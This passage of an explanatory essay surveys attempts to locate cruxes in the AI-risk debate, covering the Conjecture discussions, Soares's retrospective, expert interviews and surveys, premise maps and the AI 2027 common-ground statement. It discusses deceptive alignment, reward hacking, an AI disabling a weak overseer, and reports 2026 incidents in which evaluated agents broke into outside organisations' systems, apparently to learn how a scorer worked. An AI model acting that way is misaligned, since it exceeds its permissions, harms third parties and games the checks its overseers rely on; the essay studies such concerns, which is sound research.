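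AI's path to gold fits both interpretations. By early 2022 an OpenAI program could solve two past Olympiad problems. DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and gold followed a year later. Someone who expects gradual progress could say that this was gradual, and that Christiano had only underestimated its pace. Yudkowsky had worried about this reply in 2021, asking whether Christiano would explain away an early gold by saying that companies had started to spend more on a neglected problem. Christiano answered that he would be surprised even if they spent far more, so he can't fairly use that excuse now. But he may have been wrong about how hard Olympiad problems are for machines rather than about whether AI will suddenly become overwhelming.

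Many people were more interested in what an Olympiad gold medal implied about when powerful AI would arrive. In the discussion of the $500 bet, a commenter who appears from the replies to be Christiano wrote in 2023 that Olympiad problems were not very far from the work scientists do. The commenter thought that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, along with suitable training data, could take AI from winning gold to doing transformative research. Others thought mathematics was a special case, because computers can check proofs and AI can therefore practise without human help. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said after the July results that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt acknowledged that AI might soon overcome the remaining obstacles, but he warned against concluding too much from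 the Olympiad.

Even if the result did change someone's view of takeoff, it might hardly affect their view of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people raise their probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, as Christiano said he might. The first thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely after a hard takeoff and 40% likely after a gradual one, so their overall probability of catastrophe rises from 55% to 65%. The second thinks the danger has little to do with speed and gives 25% and 20%, so their overall probability rises from 21.5% to 22.5%.

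Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets, and thought that worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified. He and Yudkowsky had also considered writing down what they expected from AI over the next few years and asking someone to compare the two accounts later. This would not have given them a neat score, but they would have had to record why they expected each event as well as how likely it was. After the 2025 results, one reader of the bet wrote of having lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

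## What happened when alignment researchers met expressly to find cruxes?

In the MIRI conversations, people looked for cruxes between arguments about pivotal acts, utility functions and Covid tests. Those conversations encouraged the AI company Conjecture to start its own series in late 2022, with finding cruxes as one of the stated goals.

Andrea Miotti describes the format in *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (2023). Two people typed to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel. They chose topics beforehand, and the default was "How hard is Alignment?", because Conjecture disagreed with most people about it. Where possible, a moderator helped them name their cruxes, kept the conversation moving and summed up where they differed, much as Tyre's facilitator does. The discussions were shorter than the four hours Tyre likes to set aside for a serious disagreement.

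### Who took part, and what readers can see

Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the funders Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, along with some independent researchers. It most wanted people from AI companies. Their employers might object to what they said, so participants could edit the transcript afterwards or veto its publication.

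Four discussions took place, and two are public. Paul Christiano, by then at ARC, talked with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, and Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, talked with Connor Leahy, also of Conjecture. Conjecture didn't publish the third, with an OpenAI researcher, because OpenAI strongly recommended against it. Miotti announced that the fourth, with the independent researcher John Wentworth, would appear shortly. The index to the series, *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023), lists only the discussions with Christiano and Shah, and general searches found no copy of Wentworth's elsewhere.

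Miotti wrote that many people had wanted to take part but that their organisations would not let them state their positions publicly. In the comments below the post, however, the DeepMind participant, who must have been Shah, wrote that he did not expect heavy scrutiny and that it was mostly inaccurate to say DeepMind had discouraged him from speaking about AI risk. He had not yet sent the transcript to anyone there for approval because Conjecture still had to clean it up. Asked about the other organisations, Miotti replied that people from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI had not been interested at the time, and that Anthropic's people had stayed out because their company was very strict about public communication. He admitted that the post had overgeneralised.

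The public record therefore includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, and in both published discussions the pessimist works for Conjecture. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished conversations found better cruxes. Employers' caution may also discourage researchers from publishing cruxes more than ordinary opinions. To name a crux, a company's researcher might have to say in print what evidence would make them oppose the company's next release, which would be awkward.

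### What counts as work on alignment?

Christiano and Alfour talked on 11 December 2022, with Miotti moderating lightly. Christiano said he had a vague sense that Alfour was very pessimistic but didn't really know why. Alfour gave three reasons: AI companies were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with, and the race left little time to get better at it.

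Christiano asked Alfour whether he thought the race would lead companies to invest too little in alignment or to refuse to slow down when they needed to. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. This looked like a good disagreement to pursue because people could in principle work out the figure from company accounts.

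Christiano then predicted that Alfour would look at the spending, say it wasn't real alignment work, and arrive at a low total. Alfour agreed that this was his point, and said investment was therefore not a good proxy. He thought funders found it very hard to tell good work from bad, and that outsiders would struggle to separate spending on alignment from spending on public relations.

Both forecasts could even be right, because Christiano and Alfour counted different work as alignment. Suppose a company spends 20% of its budget on work that Christiano counts, and Alfour accepts only a tenth of it. Christiano's figure is then 20% and Alfour's is 2%. They discovered this difference before anyone checked a company's spending, which is what CFAR wants from the step it calls operationalising. But they still had to find out why they counted different work. Christiano suggested discussing the use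 of AI assistants to help people supervise AI, which he thought was helpful and Alfour might not.

### Can researchers study the danger in advance?

Before discussing the assistants, they argued about whether alignment researchers can learn from experiments. Alfour thought ideas such as intelligence, alignment and corrigibility were too big to study whole. He said people are bad at breaking such ideas into smaller parts unless they have plenty of numerical feedback, citing psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He therefore expected researchers to be bad at predicting when AI would change in kind, for instance by starting to store knowledge in a new way. Methods that had worked in the laboratory might then stop working.

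Christiano thought feedback would be much easier to get, and he distinguished two dangers. He was more confident about *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A strong enough AI might seize power to get that score. Christiano said researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory first and measure whether their remedies worked. In *deceptive alignment*, an AI with goals of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. If that was a real problem, he thought there was a better than 50% chance that researchers could study it the same way. He added that they can test parts of a method early. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand those of a model that isn't yet dangerous.

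Alfour replied that he didn't expect good behaviour in training to be much evidence of behaviour in real life. Christiano asked whether he meant only deceptive alignment, where Christiano already half agreed, or reward hacking too. Miotti pasted the question again so that Alfour would see it, but Alfour did not answer, and Christiano later listed it among the loose ends. If Alfour had said he meant reward hacking too, they would have had a disagreement about experiments that people could run.

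They discussed an example of a change in kind instead. Interpretability tools let people see what a neural network is representing. If people use them to find an unwanted idea in an AI and then train the AI not to represent it, the AI might learn to represent the idea in a form the tools miss. Christiano said that researchers could test for this as soon as they had the tools, and that there was a good chance companies wouldn't train AI this way. He also asked how often Alfour thought such changes happened, because researchers could study plenty of them if they were common. If only one mattered, he wanted to know why and when it would happen.

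Alfour said he expected a catastrophe to come from a change like this one. That would explain why the change and the catastrophe come close together, but not why researchers would see no milder cases beforehand. He had said earlier that the important changes didn't need to arrive at the same moment as the danger, only too late for people to study them properly. So they disagreed partly about how much time researchers would have, and neither gave a figure.

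### From a supervisor to a larger system

In Christiano's simplest version of AI supervision, one AI proposes plans and people score them with help from a supervisor AI, which answers questions about what each plan would do. If plans get low scores whenever the planner knows people would dislike them, training should favour a planner that tries to propose good ones. Christiano thought this could fail mainly because the scores might not be good enough or because the planner might be deceptively aligned.

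Alfour offered a thought experiment in which the supervisor and the people can judge plans that last a day, and the planner learns not to propose bad ones. Then the planner gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something that will go wrong much later, and the supervisor approves it. Alfour asked where this story was mistaken, and Christiano said the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains its new ability. Whatever taught the planner to think years ahead could presumably teach the supervisor too.

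Alfour tried to describe something that would help only the planner. The planner might look for techniques online, try nine that fail and find that the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor could use the tenth technique to understand the planner's proposals. It turned out that Alfour had been imagining a supervisor that didn't share the planner's experience. In Christiano's version, the planner and supervisor are parts of one network and learn from the same data, so if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor sees the answer.

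It took them a long time to sort this out. Alfour then stated a different worry, which seems to have been closer to his real one. He expected the planner to use tools and interact with its surroundings until most of the thinking happened in a system much larger than the planner. Nobody would have aligned that system, and the planner might not notice that it had become part of it.

Christiano objected that if an AI is hard to align only because it will build or join another AI that is hard to align, somebody eventually has to explain why that other AI is hard to align. He called this passing the buck. Alfour thought that people in the past had pursued aims further and further from their earlier ones as they moved from speech to writing and telecommunications, and from tribes to states and markets. Christiano found this a weak case for alarm. If people before the invention of writing had worried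 about how it would change human values, he would have told them that they had a long time to deal with it.

Alfour said that AI would change much faster than people had. Christiano replied that AI would also become faster at dealing with the changes. He said that to justify his pessimism, Alfour needed to show that AI would change in ways it was trying to avoid without getting similarly better at avoiding them. Alfour accepted this and, with half an hour left, said that it felt like a crux he wanted to explore.

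### Did Christiano and Alfour find a crux?

They used some of that time for a recap. Christiano said he understood one crux, which was that Alfour thinks that even if people align AI in the narrow sense Christiano works on, it will become part of a larger, smarter system that isn't aligned, and that Christiano's technical tools can't do much about that. Alfour added a tick. Christiano guessed that some, but not all, of their other disagreements came from this one.

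Conjecture's published summary lists several points as cruxes, but most don't fit the definition. The table compares them with two earlier candidates. Its last column is a judgement based on what the two men wrote, because neither said what he would conclude if he were wrong about a point.

| Candidate | Do they disagree about it? | Would it change a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment will get at least 5% of investment | Partly because they count different work | Probably not for Alfour, who doubts that the money would buy useful research |
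| Researchers can study the dangerous failures first | Yes, though Alfour never said which failures he meant | Perhaps for both |
| Narrowly aligned AI will join a larger system that isn't aligned | Yes | Probably, for both |
| Interpretability won't reveal thinking spread across AI systems and their tools | Hardly, since Christiano accepts that it doesn't help with this risk | Not by itself |
| One AI with something like a notepad could disempower everyone without any internal sign of it | No, they agree that it is possible in principle | Not by itself |

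The summary also includes a small disagreement about how large such a system would have to be. Christiano was sceptical that one big network working alone would be dangerous, but more open to the possibility that one network running trillions of times in parallel would be.

The larger system is the only strong candidate for a double crux. If Alfour came to believe that aligned AI could keep such a system aligned, he would lose a worry behind several of his other objections, though he would still worry about the race and the shortage of time. Christiano was fairly relaxed about the larger system because he expected AI to be much better than people at solving the problem by the time it became severe. If he learned that it wouldn't be, he could not fall back on his usual methods, since he had just agreed that they don't help. But nobody asked either man to imagine being wrong, the step that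 showed Ruth and Karim that their rival's plans weren't a crux. Neither man named an observation that could settle the question.

Miotti asked for nothing more at the end, and Alfour said he looked forward to exploring "The Crux" another time. Christiano preferred not to pursue the other threads because he thought many of them were hard to deal with until the participants had discussed the main one.

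### Shah and Leahy

Shah and Leahy also talked in December 2022, with Akash Wasil as moderator. Jimenez (2023) published the transcript the following May as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. The two began with what Soares calls the *sharp left turn*, a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it is no longer aligned.

Shah agreed with Leahy that abilities would carry over to new situations, that goals might not, and that AI would eventually improve itself in a runaway loop. He suggested that Leahy define a sharp left turn precisely instead of arguing for it, so that they would reach their cruxes faster. Wasil then asked how likely AI was to get out of control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90%. Shah said it was less likely than not, "which is probably enough for a disagreement". Wasil was surprised that two people could agree on so much and give such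 different numbers. Shah thought this was common. He didn't feel that he disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about much either, except something like "the nature of intelligence".

The most promising candidate for a crux was how suddenly an AI could become able to take over. Leahy imagined a language model that improves slightly and, for some reason, starts to act very differently. Shah found it implausible that the slightly improved model would also take over the world, and Leahy said this seemed like a crux. Shah expected at least a year between AI that pursues goals as coherently as a person and AI that takes over. Leahy wasn't so sure, but he accepted the year for the sake of argument and asked what anyone would do with that time. He still thought humanity would be in a bad position unless alignment research was already far ahead of where it stood.

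Leahy had in effect done the step CFAR calls resonating. He had imagined that Shah was right about the year and found he was still pessimistic, so the year wasn't a crux for him. A gap of twenty years might have been a crux, but they didn't try one.

Shah thought that before that year began, people would have built better tools for watching AI and trained teams to use them. The teams would notice and correct the AI whenever it did something unwanted, and it might end up with the motives they intended. Leahy objected that this assumed what it needed to show, and came close to saying that if people develop the tools to solve alignment, they will solve it. Shah answered that people were trying to make the tools, which was a strong reason to expect them. Leahy replied that people fail at many things they try to do, and that at most about 200 people were working on alignment.

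By the end they were discussing a language model that sometimes says "lilac" when it should say "violet". Shah would train it further on correct examples. Leahy wanted a technique that guaranteed the right word even in cases nobody had checked, and thought alignment would need at least that. Shah didn't accept that people had to be able to do this now. He preferred to judge progress by whether people can fix a model that does something bad when it knew enough to do something good. Leahy found this framing interesting, and then they ran out of time. The discussion had moved from what AI will do to what counts as progress, much as Ngo and Yudkowsky had ended up discussing what makes a theory trustworthy.

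A reader of the transcript found a better candidate crux than either Shah or Leahy had. Today's methods align AI roughly and patchily. The reader asked whether alignment gets easier as AI becomes more capable, because it understands better what people want, or harder, because it becomes aware of itself and of what would help it reach its goals. The reader expected it to get harder, and would have been much closer to Shah's view otherwise. The reader's view therefore depended on this question, but Leahy didn't say whether his did. Shah seems to have kept his view. In a June 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said there was still no particularly compelling argument that AI ends up with catastrophically different goals by default.

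### Do warnings slow anyone down?

Christiano and Alfour spent the last twenty minutes of their conversation on how AI companies would react to signs of danger. Events have since tested part of what they said.

Near the start, Christiano had said that if the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In a typical case among those that worried him most, he expected a delay of one to two years. Alfour agreed at first, partly because the leading companies were already concerned, but he came to doubt that they would see evidence that moved them.

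Christiano thought two kinds of evidence together would be enough for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. One was a set of tests suggesting that an AI might succeed if it tried to seize power. The other was a laboratory demonstration in which an AI behaves well under a weak overseer and then, once it is clever enough, disables the overseer on its first attempt. Alfour expected people to say that a laboratory result didn't count. He didn't expect a useful warning from the real world either, because an AI would not try to take over until it was likely to succeed.

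Christiano's forecast was connected to his view of the existing evidence. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he found that evidence less clear-cut than MIRI did, so he thought people were more likely to become more worried later. Someone who thinks the evidence is already clear has seen people ignore it, and so has less reason to expect that more evidence will worry them.

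In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September, after further incidents, announced a broader pause. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

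This is some evidence for Christiano's view. Companies stopped work that they wanted to do, and what alarmed them happened in the real world, long before anyone thought AI could take over. But the agents weren't trying to take over, so Alfour could still be right that an AI with that aim would wait. The incidents also don't show whether companies would have dismissed laboratory demonstrations.

The delays are also hard to compare with Christiano's figures. By early October 2026, the completed pauses had lasted weeks rather than months, and the broader one had just begun. OpenAI had started to release its most capable model in early September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic and Google had announced new models later that month. If one company stops for a month while its rivals carry on, overall AI progress may be delayed by much less than a month. Neither Christiano nor Alfour had said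 what would count as a delay or how confident he was, so nobody can score their forecasts as people scored the Olympiad bet.

Even a long delay might not have led Alfour and Christiano to agree. Alfour had said that the biggest problem was getting investment to the research that would make a difference, so he could see everyone stop for two years and still expect them to waste the time. Christiano had described the two scenarios that worried him most. In one, an AI is deceptively aligned and nothing similar has shown up in the laboratory. In the other, people know about the danger but can't easily fix it or say how large it is, and the world delays only a little before going ahead. The pauses of 2026 may turn out to fit the second scenario.

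The reader who restated Shah and Leahy's dispute had also been counting on near misses to make the leading companies more careful. But two other hopes also had to come true. People would have to keep a slightly superhuman AI safely contained, and learn from experiments how to align it, without fooling themselves.

### Soares after a hundred hours

Two hours may be too short. Soares had spent far longer on some of his disagreements, and in 2023 he explained why he no longer tried to resolve the old ones. He guessed that he had spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano, though it could have been 50 or 200. He had spent about 100 more with four people who worked at Open Philanthropy: Daniel Dewey (40), Nick Beckstead (30), Holden Karnofsky (20) and Tom Davidson (15).

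Soares had tried plain argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debates, and none of them seemed to resolve long-standing disagreements noticeably faster. In 2014 he had hoped that people could shut themselves in a room and come out agreeing. He now thought this didn't happen even if they spent weeks together. He wrote that the differences in worldview were "deep and fractal", and that experienced researchers already agreed about most things they could easily test.

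Soares still thought people should write down their arguments, because these often persuade bystanders. He accepted that small changes of mind might add up, and that someone more skilful might have done better in the same number of hours. One commenter was surprised that so few hours had gone into disagreements about such an important subject. Another pointed out that Soares wasn't the only person at MIRI who had tried, and that a thousand hours with one person would take up a good part of a year.

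Soares's memory of his own conversations can't show what other people could manage, since he was on one side of all of them. One of them went better than his conclusion suggests. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a long Slack exchange between them from late 2022. Soares believed that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would be dangerous for deep reasons. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did. They worked through an imaginary training process to make Soares's view more precise, then revised a summary of their disagreement until both were reasonably happy with it.

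Karnofsky changed his mind a little but still disagreed. He guessed that this was one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky, and that the other was how likely it was that a sharp left turn would leave AI far more capable than its supervisors. One reader thought the post might be the best public write-up of a double crux they knew of, although Karnofsky and Soares had not used the formal procedure.

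A commenter on Soares's retrospective requested more conversations that explicitly followed CFAR's double crux procedure, and asked how many of the hours with Christiano had used it or involved CFAR's staff. Soares's post mentions facilitators but not double crux. The commenter also suggested breaks of several days so that either person could change their mind in private without losing face.

Another commenter thought the two sides should agree on a list of experiments that would help settle their disagreement, publish the list, and stop arguing until somebody had results. Christiano and Alfour had come close to agreeing on one such experiment. Alfour thought it would be easy to build a game in which an AI learns to disable its overseer, and asked whether that would be worth doing. Christiano said it would be very valuable, and that existing demonstrations were pretty uncompelling.

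## What do interviews, premise maps and joint statements add to live debate?

Live debate is slow and includes few people. Other researchers have looked for the premises behind the dispute by questioning people separately or drawing diagrams of how the arguments fit together. In 2025 two groups of opponents also tried writing down what they agreed on.

### Asking people one at a time

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean brought a standard list of questions but let the conversation depart from it. The list covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and how likely that was, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

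Everyone in the sample took the risk at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more worried about extreme inequality, instability or the collapse of institutions. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. The interviews didn't all cover the same topics, so the eight people not counted on the takeover story may have accepted it, doubted it or never discussed it.

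Interviews are a good way to find out when people give the same answer for different reasons. Adam Gleave and Daniel Filan both doubted that developers could reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger. Gleave thought developers might run out of training data first. Filan recalled that people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about, and thought they might be making the same mistake with language models. A discovery that let models learn from far less data would address Gleave's worry but might not affect Filan's.

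However, none of the people McLean approached at MIRI was available, so the interviews include several criticisms of MIRI and hardly any replies. They also include nobody who dismisses the risk, so they can show where people who are already worried disagree with one another, but not what separates them from the sceptics.

Vael Gates had interviewed a much broader group in February and March 2022, speaking to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates had chosen 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute that hosted a talk on the results, the questions ranged from the largest benefits and risks of AI to how the researchers would like to change their colleagues' view of it. Gates also explained two arguments and asked whether each seemed valid. The first was that alignment may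 fail, and the second was that an AI has reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off, whatever its goals.

Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The interviews may not have worked better than Soares's hundred hours with Christiano, because many of the researchers Gates interviewed were new to the subject, and a "lasting effect" could be small. Gates also asked some of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. The share would probably be lower for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

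### Why the reason someone gives may not be the one that matters

Suppose a researcher tells an interviewer that she isn't worried about AI because people can always switch it off. The interviewer writes this down as her objection. A month later, a colleague shows her a model that has copied itself to another computer, and she says that a model like that is too stupid to do harm. She believed what she said about the off switch, but it was not her crux. The interviewer could have found this out by asking her to imagine that the switch didn't work, as CFAR's procedure requires. McLean's standard list has no question about what would change the person's mind.

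People who have never thought about a question also have to find a reason on the spot. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates notes that the randomly chosen researchers generally gave less carefully considered arguments than the few chosen individually. A reason someone comes up with in half a minute may be sincere but have little to do with how they reached their view.

Some people may hold a belief mainly because people they respect hold it. McLean asked participants to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions. This probably made the answers more interesting, but it also discouraged participants from mentioning their trust in others, on which their beliefs may have depended.

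Counting how often a reason comes up doesn't show whether it is a crux. If 60 out of 97 researchers say AGI is too far away to worry about, that belief could be a crux for all 60 or for none of them.

### From interviews to a survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field used Gates's transcripts to look for beliefs that people tend to hold together. Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 interviews, then turned the top nine into statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Survey respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds were from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that Field was on.

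Field then looked at which answers were correlated and identified two viewpoints. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

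The two viewpoints are clusters of beliefs, and one person can hold beliefs from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A correlation between two beliefs also doesn't show that one depends on the other, since a general optimism about technology could produce both.

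The average answers of different groups give a better clue to what divides them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
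| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

The first statement nearly restates the dispute, so a large difference there explains little. More surprisingly, safety researchers and academics differed much less about whether AI would have goals or drives of its own than about whether people could switch it off. In terms of the four premises, they were closer on unintended goals than on whether AI could overpower people or people could correct it in time. But every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered. That is too few people, mostly from one fellowship, to show whether the two groups differ this way in general, though a bigger survey could test it.

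Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI will seek power whatever its goals) or had heard only the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The influence could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

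The survey also included a small experiment. Each person read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, but about 22 people read each passage, too few to detect a modest effect, and they spent less than five minutes on it. The passages also made several points at once. To test whether a premise is a crux, a researcher would have to change people's minds about that premise alone and see whether their conclusion changed too.

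Different surveys can also seem to contradict each other. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests the answer is no. Field's 77% is compatible with this, because someone can think that researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophes without being worried about extinction.

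### Drawing the argument as a map

A premise map shows how premises connect, but not who holds them. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram with disputed questions about AI in boxes and arrows from their answers to other questions, possible disasters and research approaches. An arrow means that one answer is evidence for another, not that it logically implies it. Some arrows have a short explanation, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow if they disagree with its explanation.

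One path through the diagram starts with how people will build powerful AI:

1. *Is a collection of specialised AI systems more competent than a single integrated one?* Specialists may do each task better, but have more trouble sharing information. Suppose the single system wins.
2. *Is there an incentive to build AGI as an agent?* An agent here is one system that pursues its own goals across many subjects. If such a system is more efficient, companies have a reason to build it, though they might still decide that it is too risky.
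3. *Will the first AGI behave like an agent?* If companies respond to the incentive, it probably will.
4. *Could it become a superintelligence that resists correction?* This is a much more serious danger if AGI is an agent, because the AI may find a way around every safeguard.
5. *How sure must people be before they switch it on?* Nearly as sure as a mathematical proof would make them, since they may not get a second chance.

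Someone who answers the first question differently can end up less worried about AI risk. If AI remains a collection of separate services, people are more likely to be able to notice and fix mistakes as they go.

The map also helps explain why changing one answer may not change the conclusion. Suppose a person on this path becomes convinced that specialised systems work better. Companies then have less reason to build an agent, but Cottier and Shah also include the possibility that one develops by accident inside something people built for another purpose. The person can reach the third question by this second route and be just as worried. A premise is a crux only if every route the person finds convincing passes through it. Cottier and Shah call the third question a strong crux for people who want near-proof of safety, but it isn't a crux for everyone who fears a catastrophe, because the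 map also includes a route in which small problems build up gradually as society comes to rely on AI.

A map can record where people disagree without ensuring that they interpret its boxes in the same way. This map was available two years before the MIRI conversations. Shah had helped to draw it, and Ngo had commented on a draft. Its box on corrigibility covers whether an AI that tries to help its overseer, and keeps learning what the overseer wants, would tend to correct its own errors. Cottier and Shah had admitted that their definition was vague. Shah used the word in much the same way in 2021, and he and Yudkowsky still misunderstood each other.

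A premise map also reflects its makers' interests. One reader pointed out that this one left out the deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether AI researchers would be careful without pressure. The second omission matters here because Christiano and Alfour spent their last twenty minutes arguing about a similar question.

### Adding numbers to the map

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to build a larger map in software that could calculate probabilities. The team drew on published debates and conversations with experts. An arrow from one box to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second. Users could enter their own probabilities and see what these implied about the likelihood of a catastrophe. The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution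 suggests about AI, so it includes some of what people in this dispute call worldview.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a later model from the project, built on Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy had asked AI safety researchers to review his report and estimate the probability of each premise. The median reviewer's estimates implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but the reviewers differed so much that the team fitted a curve to the spread, which puts about one expert in ten above 17%. A few reviewers left blanks because they didn't accept the way Carlsmith had divided the argument. Comparing estimates for each premise can't locate the disagreement when someone rejects the choice of premises.

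The team also let users decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's argument against broader considerations, such as how humans became more powerful than other species. This is realistic, but it means that people can agree on every premise and still disagree about the risk. In an invented example, two people who agree on every premise both calculate a 9% risk from the premises and 1% from broader considerations. The first gives the premises three times as much weight as the broader considerations and gets 7%. The second gives the broader considerations nine times as much weight as the premises and gets 1.8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly four because the first person trusts long arguments more than the second does.

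The team's strongest example of a model helping comes from another field. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Working with a model got them to discuss specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But they were choosing among a few practical options, and engineers and biologists could measure much of what mattered. People who disagree about AI risk have little comparable data and don't yet agree on what the options are.

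Drawing these maps by hand also takes a long time. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a plan to have software extract them from written arguments. That would be faster, but software is more likely to find premises that writers have stated than assumptions they never noticed, and Tyre thinks the unnoticed ones often matter most.

### One person's list

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to Stanford students, Shlegeris (2020) set out the argument that persuaded him to work on AI safety, rather than one meant to persuade everyone. He also said which beliefs he would have to lose before he would stop.

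His first crux was that AGI would be a "big deal" if it appeared in a world like the present one. He meant that making detailed plans for what to do afterwards would be foolish, as it would be if aliens were about to invade. He raised the objection that if an AGI cost $500,000 an hour to run, hardly anyone would hire it and little would change, whereas at $10 an hour the effects would be wild. This did not trouble him much because, by an estimate he trusted, renting as much computing power as a human brain uses would cost only about $6 an hour.

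Shlegeris's second crux was that AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years and before anything else transformed the world. If he came to believe that people would first learn to scan human brains and run them on computers, he would give AI safety a lower priority. When he was about 15, he found the case for AI risk convincing without noticing that it depended on this assumption. He now recommends writing down every step of the argument, putting question marks where reasons are missing, and admitting when the only reason for a step is that clever people seem to believe it. McLean's instructions discouraged people from giving that reason.

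The list comes closer to CFAR's definition of a crux than most of what the interviewers collected, because Shlegeris says what he would do if he were wrong. But his conclusion is about how to spend his career. Learning that brain scanning was coming first would change his plans without making AI any safer, so it need not be a crux for someone arguing about the size of the risk. The list also gives only one person's cruxes, while a double crux must be a crux for both people in the disagreement.

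### Writing down what both sides accept

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 describe very different futures. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

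That led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk magazine published in November. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. It lists eleven points on which they agree. They thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them. They thought that a rapid leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

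The first two agreements are the most useful for finding a crux. Both concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply. All the authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world will not be normal at all if people build and deploy it within the next decade. Kapoor and colleagues say the normal-technology view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The authors therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will be built and deployed that soon, and largely agree on what it would mean. A double crux requires this pattern, and few of the recorded debates came as close to it.

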